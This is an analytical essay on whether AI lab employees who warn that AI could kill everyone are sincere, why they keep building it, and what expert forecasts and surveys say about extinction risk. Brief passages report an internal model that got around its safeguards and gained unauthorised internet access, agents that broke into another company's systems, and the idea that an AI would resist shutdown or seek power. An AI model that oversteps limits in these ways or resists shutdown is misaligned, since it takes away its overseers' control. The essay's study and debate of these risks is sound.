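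It is unclear how much money Coxon gave up. Alexander writes that it was "likely" millions of dollars, while Mills gives no figure. Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, describes the researcher Andrew Ho, who held $700,000 of OpenAI equity after eight months there. At the same rate, six months would be worth about $525,000. Anthropic may have offered Coxon much more, and its shares may be worth more by now. The total could easily reach millions if it includes shares he would have earned by staying several years, but anyone who leaves a well-paid job gives up future pay. The amount he could have kept by waiting until November is better evidence of whether he means what he says.

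Ho's case also shows that people leave AI companies for other reasons. He quit because he thought the companies were tremendously overvalued, and someone who expects the shares to crash loses little by giving them up. Coxon gave a different reason, and he still owns shares in OpenAI. His warning accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, so any effect it has on OpenAI's value probably costs him money.

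He was also more careful in his interview with Axios than one would expect from someone inventing a scandal for attention. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. This is milder than his post, which said that neither company was acting responsibly.

When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, the company wanted departing employees to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He refused, which Alexander reports could have cost him $2 million in equity. OpenAI abandoned the policy after it became public, but he couldn't have counted on that when he refused.

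His refusal to sign is a better test than an ordinary resignation, because the money was a payment for silence, and someone with no serious criticism to make would lose nothing by signing. He might still have refused out of anger or on principle. The refusal also can't confirm his estimate of about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone, since someone who put the chance at 20% might well have refused too.

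Hinton gave up less. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks, according to Lichtenberg, but he was 75 and famous, and could have retired at any time. His pride may have suffered more than his income, because he was warning people about technology he had spent his life developing.

A stated willingness to make a hypothetical sacrifice is weak evidence of sincerity. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote, in a post that Zeteo reproduced, that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% higher chance of survival. He may well mean it, but nobody can offer him that trade, so someone who didn't mean it could say the same thing without giving anything up. Zeteo asked whether he and his colleagues would really do it once Anthropic had sold shares to the public. Keeping the shares wouldn't prove him insincere, because destroying them would not raise anyone's chance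 of survival.

### Experts with less to sell

Alexander writes that neither Hinton nor Bengio was "affiliated with a major AI company". This is wrong about Hinton, who worked at Google for ten years after it bought his start-up in 2013. Alexander's own essay mentions that Hinton quit his job there. Hinton has been independent of Google since 2023, and his warnings don't benefit the company. But he isn't an outsider, because he earned money from AI before he warned about it.

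Bengio has less to gain from warning about AI. He is a professor in Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Hinton and LeCun. He began campaigning about the dangers of AI in 2023 and has since founded LawZero, a nonprofit that works on safer AI. LawZero depends on donors who take the danger seriously, so he does have some interest in the matter. But he was already one of the most cited scientists in the world before he began campaigning, and he didn't need the publicity. He also has a reason to hope he is wrong, because otherwise his life's work may have helped to cause a catastrophe.

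One of Coxon's critics, Nathan Lambert, also defends his sincerity. Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, puts the probability of complete extinction so low that "it isn't worth discussing". He supports open models, which anyone can download and run, and fears that the panic will lead governments to restrict them. It would help his case if Coxon were a fraud, yet he writes that Coxon "is acting genuinely and with good intentions", and he rejects attacks based on Coxon's personal life or the details of his account on X. Lambert would be much less likely to defend Coxon if he had found good reason to doubt him.

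### What people say in private

Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers sound calmer in the press than in private. If the warnings were a sales pitch, one would expect them to sound more alarmed in public. He also told WIRED that colleagues had called the next year or two "crunch time for humanity" (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*).

Marks's remark that concern rises with seniority fits this account. Senior staff know more about unreleased models, and they own more shares, which would lose value if the public turned against AI. But the pattern could instead arise because people who joined early, when AI companies were small and strange places to work, were unusually worried from the start and have since been promoted. Senior staff may also talk about the danger more because it is part of their job.

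Both claims are hearsay. Coxon doesn't name the executives, and nobody has published recordings of what they said. He might remember the frightened conversations better than the dull ones, and people might express more fear to a colleague who is obviously afraid. His report is good evidence about the executives only to people who already trust him.

Emails that courts and companies have released avoid this problem, since anyone can read them. In 2017 OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Brockman wrote to Musk that the structure he wanted could leave him with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", as ABC News reported in *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do practically any mental task a person can. OpenAI was far from building it then, but they were already arguing over who would control it.

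That makes it hard to believe that they made up their claims about AI's enormous power for customers. But the danger they describe in this passage is that one man would control the technology, and people can fear a dictator armed with AI without expecting AI to kill anyone. OpenAI published the messages during its dispute with Musk, so it had a reason to choose ones that made him look bad.

### The people nobody hears from

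News coverage of resignations could easily make fear seem more widespread at AI companies than it is, because employees who are happy with their work have no reason to announce it. Fortune notes that dramatic departures are fairly common in the industry, and that until September most of the public criticism was about OpenAI.

Public resignations over safety are good evidence about the people who left, but the number of resignations can't show how many employees are afraid. Suppose five people publicly resign over safety from a hypothetical company with 5,000 employees. Perhaps 50 employees are deeply afraid and one in ten of them quits, or perhaps 2,500 are and one in 500 quits.

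Some people who say nothing may also be worried. Kokotajlo refused to sign OpenAI's agreement, but others who left may have signed and kept quiet. Employees may stay silent because they have a mortgage, depend on a visa, or hope to change the company from inside.

Leaving can also bring fame or a new career as a campaigner, which some people might value more than shares. Coxon was on CNN explaining his fears within two days of resigning. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit that warns about AI, and his appearance on Joe Rogan's podcast came out on the day Coxon resigned.

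Speakers' sincerity should be judged by what they could expect when they decided to speak publicly. The last Anthropic researcher to resign with a public warning, Mrinank Sharma, had reached about a million people, so Coxon had little reason to expect to reach more than a hundred million. Lambert thinks nobody, including Coxon, foresaw such a large audience.

Lambert believes that Coxon planned the publicity. Coxon arranged an exclusive story with the Wall Street Journal, and Lambert suspects that Coxon also told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread his posts. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and regards it as normal practice. The planning is almost no help in judging whether Coxon is sincere, because someone who truly thought everyone was in danger and someone who wanted to be famous would both want as large an audience as possible.

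### Sincere belief in a close group

Lambert is harsher about the people who still work at the labs. He finds many of them, especially at Anthropic, "out of touch", though he doesn't accuse them of lying. He and his friends outside the labs agree that they work with "a religious energy". He argues that anyone who spends every day among people who expect superintelligence soon will find the idea more and more normal.

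Employees of an AI company may share a belief without anyone being dishonest, partly because companies choose whom to hire and people choose where to apply. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks candidates what they would do if its stock fell to zero. This question favours people who believe in the company's mission, as well as people who can guess what answer the company wants.

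People also learn from each other. Lichtenberg describes information cascades, in which people see many others endorse a view and sensibly trust the others' judgment more than their own. For example, one respected researcher might study the danger and become worried. A second, who finds the question confusing, might defer to the first, and a third might defer to both. Eventually a hundred people could be sincerely worried, though only one has worked through the evidence.

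Two people's agreement is worth more than one person's opinion if they reached the same view separately, but if the second copied the first, it adds almost nothing. The dozen or so researchers who backed Coxon on X know each other's arguments, and many of them know each other. Their posts are good evidence that the belief is common among them, but much weaker evidence that it is right than the same number of independent opinions would be.

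Early believers have another reason to trust their own circle, because many of them predicted rapid AI progress when most experts dismissed the idea, and they were repeatedly right. Lambert gives them full credit for this but points out that it doesn't mean they are right about what comes next.

His own opinion could have a similar origin. He says it is "a common agreement" among his friends at other organisations that lab employees are out of touch, and these friends presumably influence each other too. Skeptics who mostly talk to other skeptics can also become sincerely overconfident. When any close group shares a belief, there is reason to look for the arguments behind it.

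### Which speakers to believe

Safety researchers such as Hubinger and Marks are very probably sincere. Many chose the field because they were worried, some of them when it offered few jobs and little prestige. Turner wrote that at DeepMind, preventing AI from killing everyone "was literally my day job". Safety researchers do have a financial interest in people believing AI is dangerous, since nobody would pay for their work if AI were obviously safe. But people with their skills could earn at least as much by making AI more capable, so money is a poor explanation for their choice.

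Other lab employees differ more from each other. Lichtenberg reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist also signed, so a junior employee took little risk by signing. A person could also support such tools because of hacking or unemployment rather than extinction. Lambert thinks the employees who share Coxon's views are "a substantial group", but he isn't sure they are a majority. Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers put money before the mission, so he evidently doesn't think fear of extinction drives all of them.

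Executives are the hardest group to judge. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold almost equal stakes worth about $200 billion in total, or nearly $29 billion each (Gerut, 2026, *Anthropic's 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*). With so much money involved, their public statements, whether alarming or reassuring, are weak evidence of what they believe.

After Coxon resigned, Amodei said that he agreed with him "much more" than he disagreed, as quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*. The two men could agree that AI is dangerous and still disagree about whether Anthropic is behaving responsibly, so paddo goes too far in concluding that they never disagreed about the facts. The reply is only modest evidence that Amodei was sincere, because several of his own researchers had already backed Coxon in public, and contradicting them would have been awkward whatever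 he thought.

His record from 2013 and 2017 is more convincing than anything he says now. Based on that record, he probably really does consider AI very dangerous, though it can't confirm his 25% estimate. Legg's record supports a similar conclusion. The evidence for Altman is mixed because he spoke most strongly about the danger around the time he was recruiting people to help start OpenAI.

In the wider field, most researchers own no shares in AI companies, and the ESPAI's respondents had little reason to lie. A professor who writes "5%" in a survey and then goes back to work may be as honest as Coxon, but nothing shows that the professor would give up half a million dollars over that belief.

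## Why do people who fear the technology keep building it?

They usually answer that somebody will build it whatever they do, and that the danger is smaller if careful people take part. A person can honestly believe this and still expect a serious chance of disaster, so staying in the job is poor evidence that someone is only pretending to fear the technology. The belief may be wrong, though, and it is very convenient for people with well-paid jobs at AI companies.

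### The case against the builders

One objection is that anyone who really believed AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone would stop building it, so those who continue can't believe it. An engineer who thought a bridge had a 10% chance of collapsing would close it. Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills every human being within a decade above 10%, yet he still works for a company that develops AI. No salary could make up for that risk, the objection goes, since he and everyone he knows would die. Hubinger at least works on making AI safer, while many of his colleagues work on making it more capable.

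Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the danger is real. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, he writes that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should "maybe stop doing that" and need "a damn good reason" to carry on.

Newport is angrier, and accuses Anthropic's researchers of announcing that they are building what they believe to be a weapon of mass destruction and then declaring that they "have no interest in stopping". In the posts he quotes, Hubinger and Marks didn't say they had no interest in stopping, though neither said he was leaving. Newport thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of system: agents with hacking tools that run for days with no supervision and almost no limits on what they may do. He believes OpenAI and Anthropic could abandon these with "essentially zero impact on their projected revenue".

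AI companies want AI that can work for days on its own because they expect it to do their research. OpenAI's chief scientist writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that the company aims its research at recursive self-improvement because it sees no other way to "remain at the frontier of AI research".

Newport guesses that the builders follow an ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it. In *Contra Scott on SURA*, Vitalik Buterin (2026) describes a similar reaction, which is to ask whether people who sincerely expect catastrophe and build at full speed anyway are "some kind of death cult". Both complaints depend on the builders believing what they say, so neither is evidence that they are lying.

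### The reasons builders give

The most common reason is that stopping would only let somebody else take the lead. According to Coxon, as reported by The Next Web, his former colleagues see the hazards clearly but expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Anthropic used this argument in February 2026, when it dropped a safety commitment that could have blocked the release of a model. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, adds that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

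He expects those benefits to be enormous, including cures for most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure only a few years later. About 60 million people die every year, so anyone who shares his hopes will think a long delay would let many people die. But even if AI could prevent all of those deaths, delaying it by a year would save lives on balance if the delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, which would prevent 80 million expected deaths.

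Builders also argue that a careful company makes the whole industry safer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk of developing AI depends on how developers train, test and restrain their models, and isn't fixed like the odds of a dice roll. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic for one of its safety practices to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits do this.

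Christiano gave a similar reason for joining OpenAI's board, although he oversees the company and doesn't build its models. In his September statement, he wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He joined because he thought OpenAI could reduce the risk significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

The last common reason is that safety research needs powerful models. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models could hardly deceive anyone, and compares studying their alignment then to studying human psychology in bacteria. Pachocki points out that advances in safety have mostly come with advances in capability. For example, researchers couldn't monitor a model's written reasoning until models reasoned in writing. This is a good argument for studying powerful models, but a weaker one for quickly building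 stronger ones. Amodei himself calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so researchers would still have plenty to study if companies stopped building stronger ones.

Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence, to secure computer systems and stop rogue agents. He warns that this must not become "an excuse for recklessness". The argument is awkward because some of the rogue agents come from the companies that would provide the defence. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July.

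### Expecting disaster and taking part

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher thinks there is a 20% chance of everyone dying if a rival company leads and a 15% chance if her own company does. If those are the only two possibilities, keeping her company ahead lowers the risk by five percentage points, or 400 million fewer expected deaths. She would struggle to find a more useful job. Yet she still thinks there is a 15% chance that her own employer will build a system that kills everyone.

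The bridge engineer can remove the danger by closing the bridge, but the researcher can only stop working on AI herself. The size of the risk therefore matters less to her decision than the difference she makes to it. This argument would give her a good reason to stay if she thought her company's lead would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, but no reason if she thought the risk was 60% whichever company led.

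Someone who builds the technology could also want everybody to stop. According to an essay on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2025), many people who join AI companies to make them safer consider the race unacceptable and would prefer a ban. Pachocki directs research towards recursive self-improvement but doesn't think that greatly accelerating the field is "the right collective action". In a reply quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026), Scott Alexander, who has defended staying in the race, says his first choice is a pause that all governments agree on and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

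### When joining makes things worse

The researcher's calculation leaves out her company's effect on the race. A new competitor gives the others a reason to hurry, which may raise the risk no matter who leads. The next table adds a third invented number, for a world in which her company never existed and its rival felt less pressure.

| What happens | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|
| Her company never enters, and the rival takes its time | 12% |
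| Her company enters and leads | 15% |
| Her company enters and the rival leads | 20% |

Founding the company was then a mistake, even if it was certain to lead. If it had only a 50% chance of leading, founding it raised the risk from 12% to 17.5%. But once both companies are racing, nobody can bring the risk back to 12%. Her staying may still help, so she and others like her can each be right to stay even though nobody should have started the race.

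Whether the company was right to enter depends on the number in the first row, which nobody can observe. If the rival would have raced just as hard alone, that number is 20% and entering was right. Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field", though he thinks Anthropic's record justifies its strategy. In the essay *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous critic CA23 grants that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. But the critic expects it to have a lead of less than a month when it most needs time for safety work, which wouldn't leave much room for caution.

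Every competitor can reason the same way. In 2015 Altman wanted someone other than Google to develop AI first, and he co-founded OpenAI. Amodei later left OpenAI to co-found Anthropic. If each company thinks the world is safer with itself in the lead, all of them will race, though they can't all be right. Buterin finds the same logic (AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should hurry) in openly nationalist calls for America to win and in Alexander's much gentler case for the more careful companies.

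Companies also have options between racing and closing down. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposes that one company stop research on new capabilities, move the staff to alignment and products, and start again if the others don't follow. The company would lose some of its lead, but it wouldn't leave the field to its rivals for good. The argument that stopping alone achieves nothing is much weaker against this plan, although Irving concedes that companies would have to judge their rivals' intentions from ambiguous evidence.

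Money and status make it easy to get the calculation wrong. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for slower progress, his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. An employee who decides that the world needs her at Anthropic keeps her salary, equity and interesting colleagues. Christiano has warned that his own estimates can swing widely from day to day, so a five-point difference between two companies is far too small for anyone to be sure of, and wishful thinking could easily produce it.

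### What the companies did after September

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September, and Altman and Musk responded favourably. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reported that a call for a global slowdown was gaining support from the heads of some of the largest AI companies. Six days before Amodei's essay, Pachocki had written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". Alongside his warning, OpenAI announced that experiments per researcher had reached a record in mid-August, according to Fortune (2026).

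By November, some staff wanted more than a slowdown. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told her many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some insiders thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Researchers also told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

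Her sources were anonymous, and "many employees" could mean fifty or a thousand. Employees who think a model is unsafe to release may fear that criminals would use it for hacking, without expecting it to kill everyone. But the warning is unlikely to be a sales pitch, because anonymous sources gain no fame from it and these sources were criticising their own executives.

One option under discussion was keeping the strongest models inside the companies. This would make misuse by outsiders harder, but it wouldn't prevent recursive self-improvement, because the companies could still use the models to build better ones. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down even if that hurt the company. OpenAI's spokesperson said that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

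OpenAI and Anthropic have both delayed some training. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI did so in September, after an internal model got around its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model from November until at least January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026). Anthropic also agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assess its models and safety practices.

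On 30 November Amodei also promised that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. He wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the offer hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that Anthropic will lose control of its AI after six more generations, in which case six 14-day waits would delay that loss by 84 days.

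On the same assumption, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months. That is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September could greatly reduce the risk. So his legal proposal fits his stated beliefs fairly well, but what Anthropic will do alone would gain less than a quarter of that time.

These delays are real, but they may not have cost much. The Straits Times links the short waiting period to investor pressure, yet Anthropic's shares were up about 8% on the morning of the announcement. They had fallen below their offer price the week before, though, and one morning's trading can have many causes. Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Outsiders can't tell whether it would, because the company still thinks AI can be built safely.

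### What staying shows about belief and blame

Continuing to build AI is weak evidence that someone doesn't fear it, because most people would stay in their jobs either way. In the invented example of the researcher who forfeited her shares, 94 in 100 people who sincerely feared AI would have stayed, as would 98 in 100 who were pretending to. A listener who was 50% confident that a speaker was sincere should therefore still be 49% confident after learning that the speaker stayed.

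The inconsistency objection assumes that nearly everyone who was afraid would leave. If 80 in 100 would leave, learning that a researcher stayed should lower a listener's confidence that she is afraid to 17%. But people can keep doing something they believe is dangerous, as doctors who smoke do. Frightened researchers have the same reasons to stay that other builders give, some of them good, and they also have mortgages and friends at work.

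Sincerely fearing the technology doesn't excuse building it, and may make building it worse, since a manufacturer who knows that a product is poisonous is more to blame than one who doesn't. Mowshowitz thinks that building something that might kill everyone breaks the kind of moral rule that good consequences don't excuse, though he doesn't believe that morality consists of such rules. Someone who judges actions only by their results would excuse the researcher if she actually lowered the risk from 20% to 15%, but would blame the founders if they had raised it from 12%.

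Coxon also objected that private companies shouldn't choose on their own to develop AI this powerful. His objection holds even if their calculations are correct. If the researcher is right, everyone else also faces a 15% chance of death, and none of them has seen her reasons for thinking it would otherwise be 20%.

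## Does sincere belief make the danger likely?

AI researchers' sincere belief that AI could kill everyone is some evidence of danger, but it doesn't show that the danger is likely. For centuries doctors sincerely believed that bleeding patients cured fevers. A belief is evidence only if people would be less likely to hold it if it were false. The researchers' belief partly meets this condition, because they would presumably worry less if their models always behaved as intended. But no AI has killed a large part of humanity, so they have had no chance to learn whether their estimates of that risk are too high or too low.

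### When expert judgement is reliable

Experts tend to judge well when they soon find out whether they were right, as weather forecasters do every day but political analysts often don't. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed in the 1980s that highly respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock then collected thousands of expert forecasts and found that they did little better than simple rules such as assuming nothing would change.

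Groups can forecast well when they get regular feedback. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions from four forecasting platforms. The groups' probabilities generally matched how often the events happened, though some highly consequential areas showed systematic bias. The forecasts covered periods from hours to years, whereas forecasts of extinction often cover decades.

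So far, AI researchers have only been able to check their predictions about how fast AI improves. Those who expected rapid progress have a good record, which deserves some weight because a system that could kill most people would probably have to be very capable. But that record doesn't show whether they are right about what such a system would do or how people would respond.

AI researchers also know how unreliable training can be and how models behave when their input suggests that nobody is monitoring them. This helps them judge whether developers will lose control of a system. How many people would then die depends on other things, such as how fast an engineered virus spreads, whether engineers can restart a power grid, and how governments behave in a crisis. Epidemiologists, engineers and historians know more about these.

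People who understand a weapon can badly misjudge its effect on a society. Before the Second World War, British officials expected bombing to kill about 600,000 people in the first two months. German air attacks killed about 60,000 British civilians in the whole war. The officials were right that bombers would reach the cities but greatly overestimated how many people each ton of bombs would kill.

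Disaster specialists can make the opposite mistake. A biologist who knows how often terrorists have failed to make biological weapons may imagine AI as a better search engine for those terrorists, rather than a system that understands biology better than she does. A good forecast of mass death from AI requires knowledge of both AI and disasters, which few people have.

### The tournament of 2022

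In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 89 superforecasters, who are skilled general forecasters, and 80 experts on AI, biology, nuclear weapons, climate and long-term risks in general. From June to October the participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams and revised them. The organisers paid for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so on those questions the organisers rewarded participants for correctly predicting what the others would say.

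The two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other danger, and least about nuclear war, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives these median forecasts:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
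| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The tournament counted a population below 5,000 as extinction. It didn't ask about most people dying, but if those deaths came within a few years of each other, a participant's probability for that outcome should lie roughly between their answers to the two questions. The median probability of it happening by 2100 would then be between 3% and 12% for the AI experts, and between about 0.4% and 2% for the superforecasters.

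The superforecasters and AI experts disagreed mostly about what powerful AI would do, rather than how soon it would arrive. In a follow-up survey, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. Even with that assumption, the experts' median was six times the superforecasters', compared with about nine times without it.

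Some participants doubted that an AI could kill everyone even if it tried, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the great effort needed to reach them. Others replied that an AI could use many methods, from biological weapons to attacks on supply chains, and might need to succeed only once. Remoteness is a good reason to expect some survivors, but a much weaker reason to expect most people to survive, since most people live in or near cities.

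Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion changed neither side's views much. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought, because they would not be proved wrong any time soon. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried the others were. This fits that explanation, but also a sincere belief that the danger is some way off. Several participants later gave more mundane reasons for the lack of agreement, such as tiredness and the difficulty of settling complicated questions in comment threads.

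There are reasons to distrust the experts' higher numbers. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and people in that movement have worried about AI for years. Participants who best predicted other people's forecasts also gave lower risks. Among the AI experts, the top fifth on this measure gave a median 0.24% chance of extinction by 2100, though that was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage on this measure came from predicting one another's forecasts, which may only mean that they knew each other's opinions well.

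### How the forecasts turned out

By September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. The table shows the probability each group had given to what happened.

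| AI result | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

This record is a reason to raise the superforecasters' estimate of the risk, because they gave a higher one when they assumed that AGI would arrive. But even then their median was only 1%, and their mistakes about the speed of progress don't show that their other judgments were wrong.

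It also doesn't show that specialists are better forecasters in general. Climate experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, and were less accurate. Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did worse on average than a rule that assumed no change, partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen.

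Participants' accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, although the institute had hoped that the most accurate forecasters would share a view of the long-term risks. The results so far therefore give little reason to trust the worried participants more than the relaxed ones, or vice versa.

### What the newer panel expects

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has also run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) shows that both experts and superforecasters raised their forecasts of AI's impact on society between summer 2025 and spring 2026. On a scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, the superforecasters'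 average for 2040 rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. If AGI arrives this century, the superforecasters now expect it slightly sooner than the experts do, with a median date of 2047 rather than 2050.

Both groups may still be underestimating how fast AI will improve. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would have an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos reached 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

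In the next survey, LEAP asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median expert puts the chance at 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030, the figures are 5% and 10%.

Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% for extinction within a decade looks very high compared with these. Even assuming rapid progress, the median LEAP expert gives half that probability to a disaster that might kill only a tenth of humanity, and over a longer period. Hubinger may know things the panel doesn't, but citing his figure as the opinion of experts would overstate the typical expert's estimate.

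The panel expects AI to do serious harm, despite its lower numbers. The median expert gives a 62% chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The superforecasters, who gave much lower extinction risks than the experts in 2022, say 70%.

### Why do experts disagree?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) looked for the beliefs behind such disagreements. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 responded. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, about a sixth worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers.

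Respondents' answers formed two clusters. The first group saw AI as a tool that people can control. They tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", and that people overstate catastrophic risks. The second group saw advanced AI as an agent that might resist control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group generally wanted AGI sooner.

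Most respondents were at neither extreme. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% agreed with both. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% could consistently think that it warrants concern and that the 20% estimates they often hear are too high.

Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things in order to reach them. For example, an AI told to cure cancer and one told to make money would both have a reason to avoid being switched off, since neither could finish its task if it were off. Only 21% of respondents knew this idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

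People who knew less about these ideas were less worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AIs more capable than themselves) thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. If he is right, many researchers who give low probabilities haven't considered the main arguments, and their opinions should count for less. But scepticism could also be the reason they don't know the research. People who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it, while people who fear it may read a lot about it. In that case, a link between knowing the research and fearing AI would not be evidence that the danger is real.

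The link between knowing the terms and worrying about AI is also weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with thinking that people overstate the risks, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. Part of that correlation may come from the safety researchers, who knew the terms and were far more worried than anyone else. Most of them came from an AI safety fellowship that also funded the survey.

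An experiment within the survey could have separated the two explanations. Field randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three of them warnings about AI or other technologies and one an ordinary news article. Their opinions barely changed. This is slight evidence against the idea that sceptics haven't heard the arguments, but only 87 people got that far in the survey, about 22 per text, and five minutes is too little time to learn a field.

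### The dissenters' reasons

Many well-known sceptics have heard the arguments. Field reports that Yann LeCun puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at effectively zero. In a 2019 article, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate. They said humans have that desire because they evolved as social animals competing for status and mates, and AI has no such history. LeCun also doubts that language models can reach human-level intelligence, because they learn mainly from text and understand the physical world poorly.

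The usual reply to LeCun's first argument is instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI could seek power without enjoying it if power helped it finish its task. LeCun expects engineers to build in limits that prevent this, as they make aircraft safe by improving the design over many years. He and Hubinger therefore disagree mainly about whether developers can get such limits to work, in a system more capable than the developers themselves, before a failure becomes too large to correct. Better experiments could narrow that disagreement.

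Other sceptics think an AI would need people too much to kill them. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers argue that AI depends on people to mine metals, make chips and run power stations, so a superintelligence would try to keep humanity alive. They say it could do without us only if robots took over the whole economy, and that people could intervene at every large step towards that. They consider extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, though not impossible.

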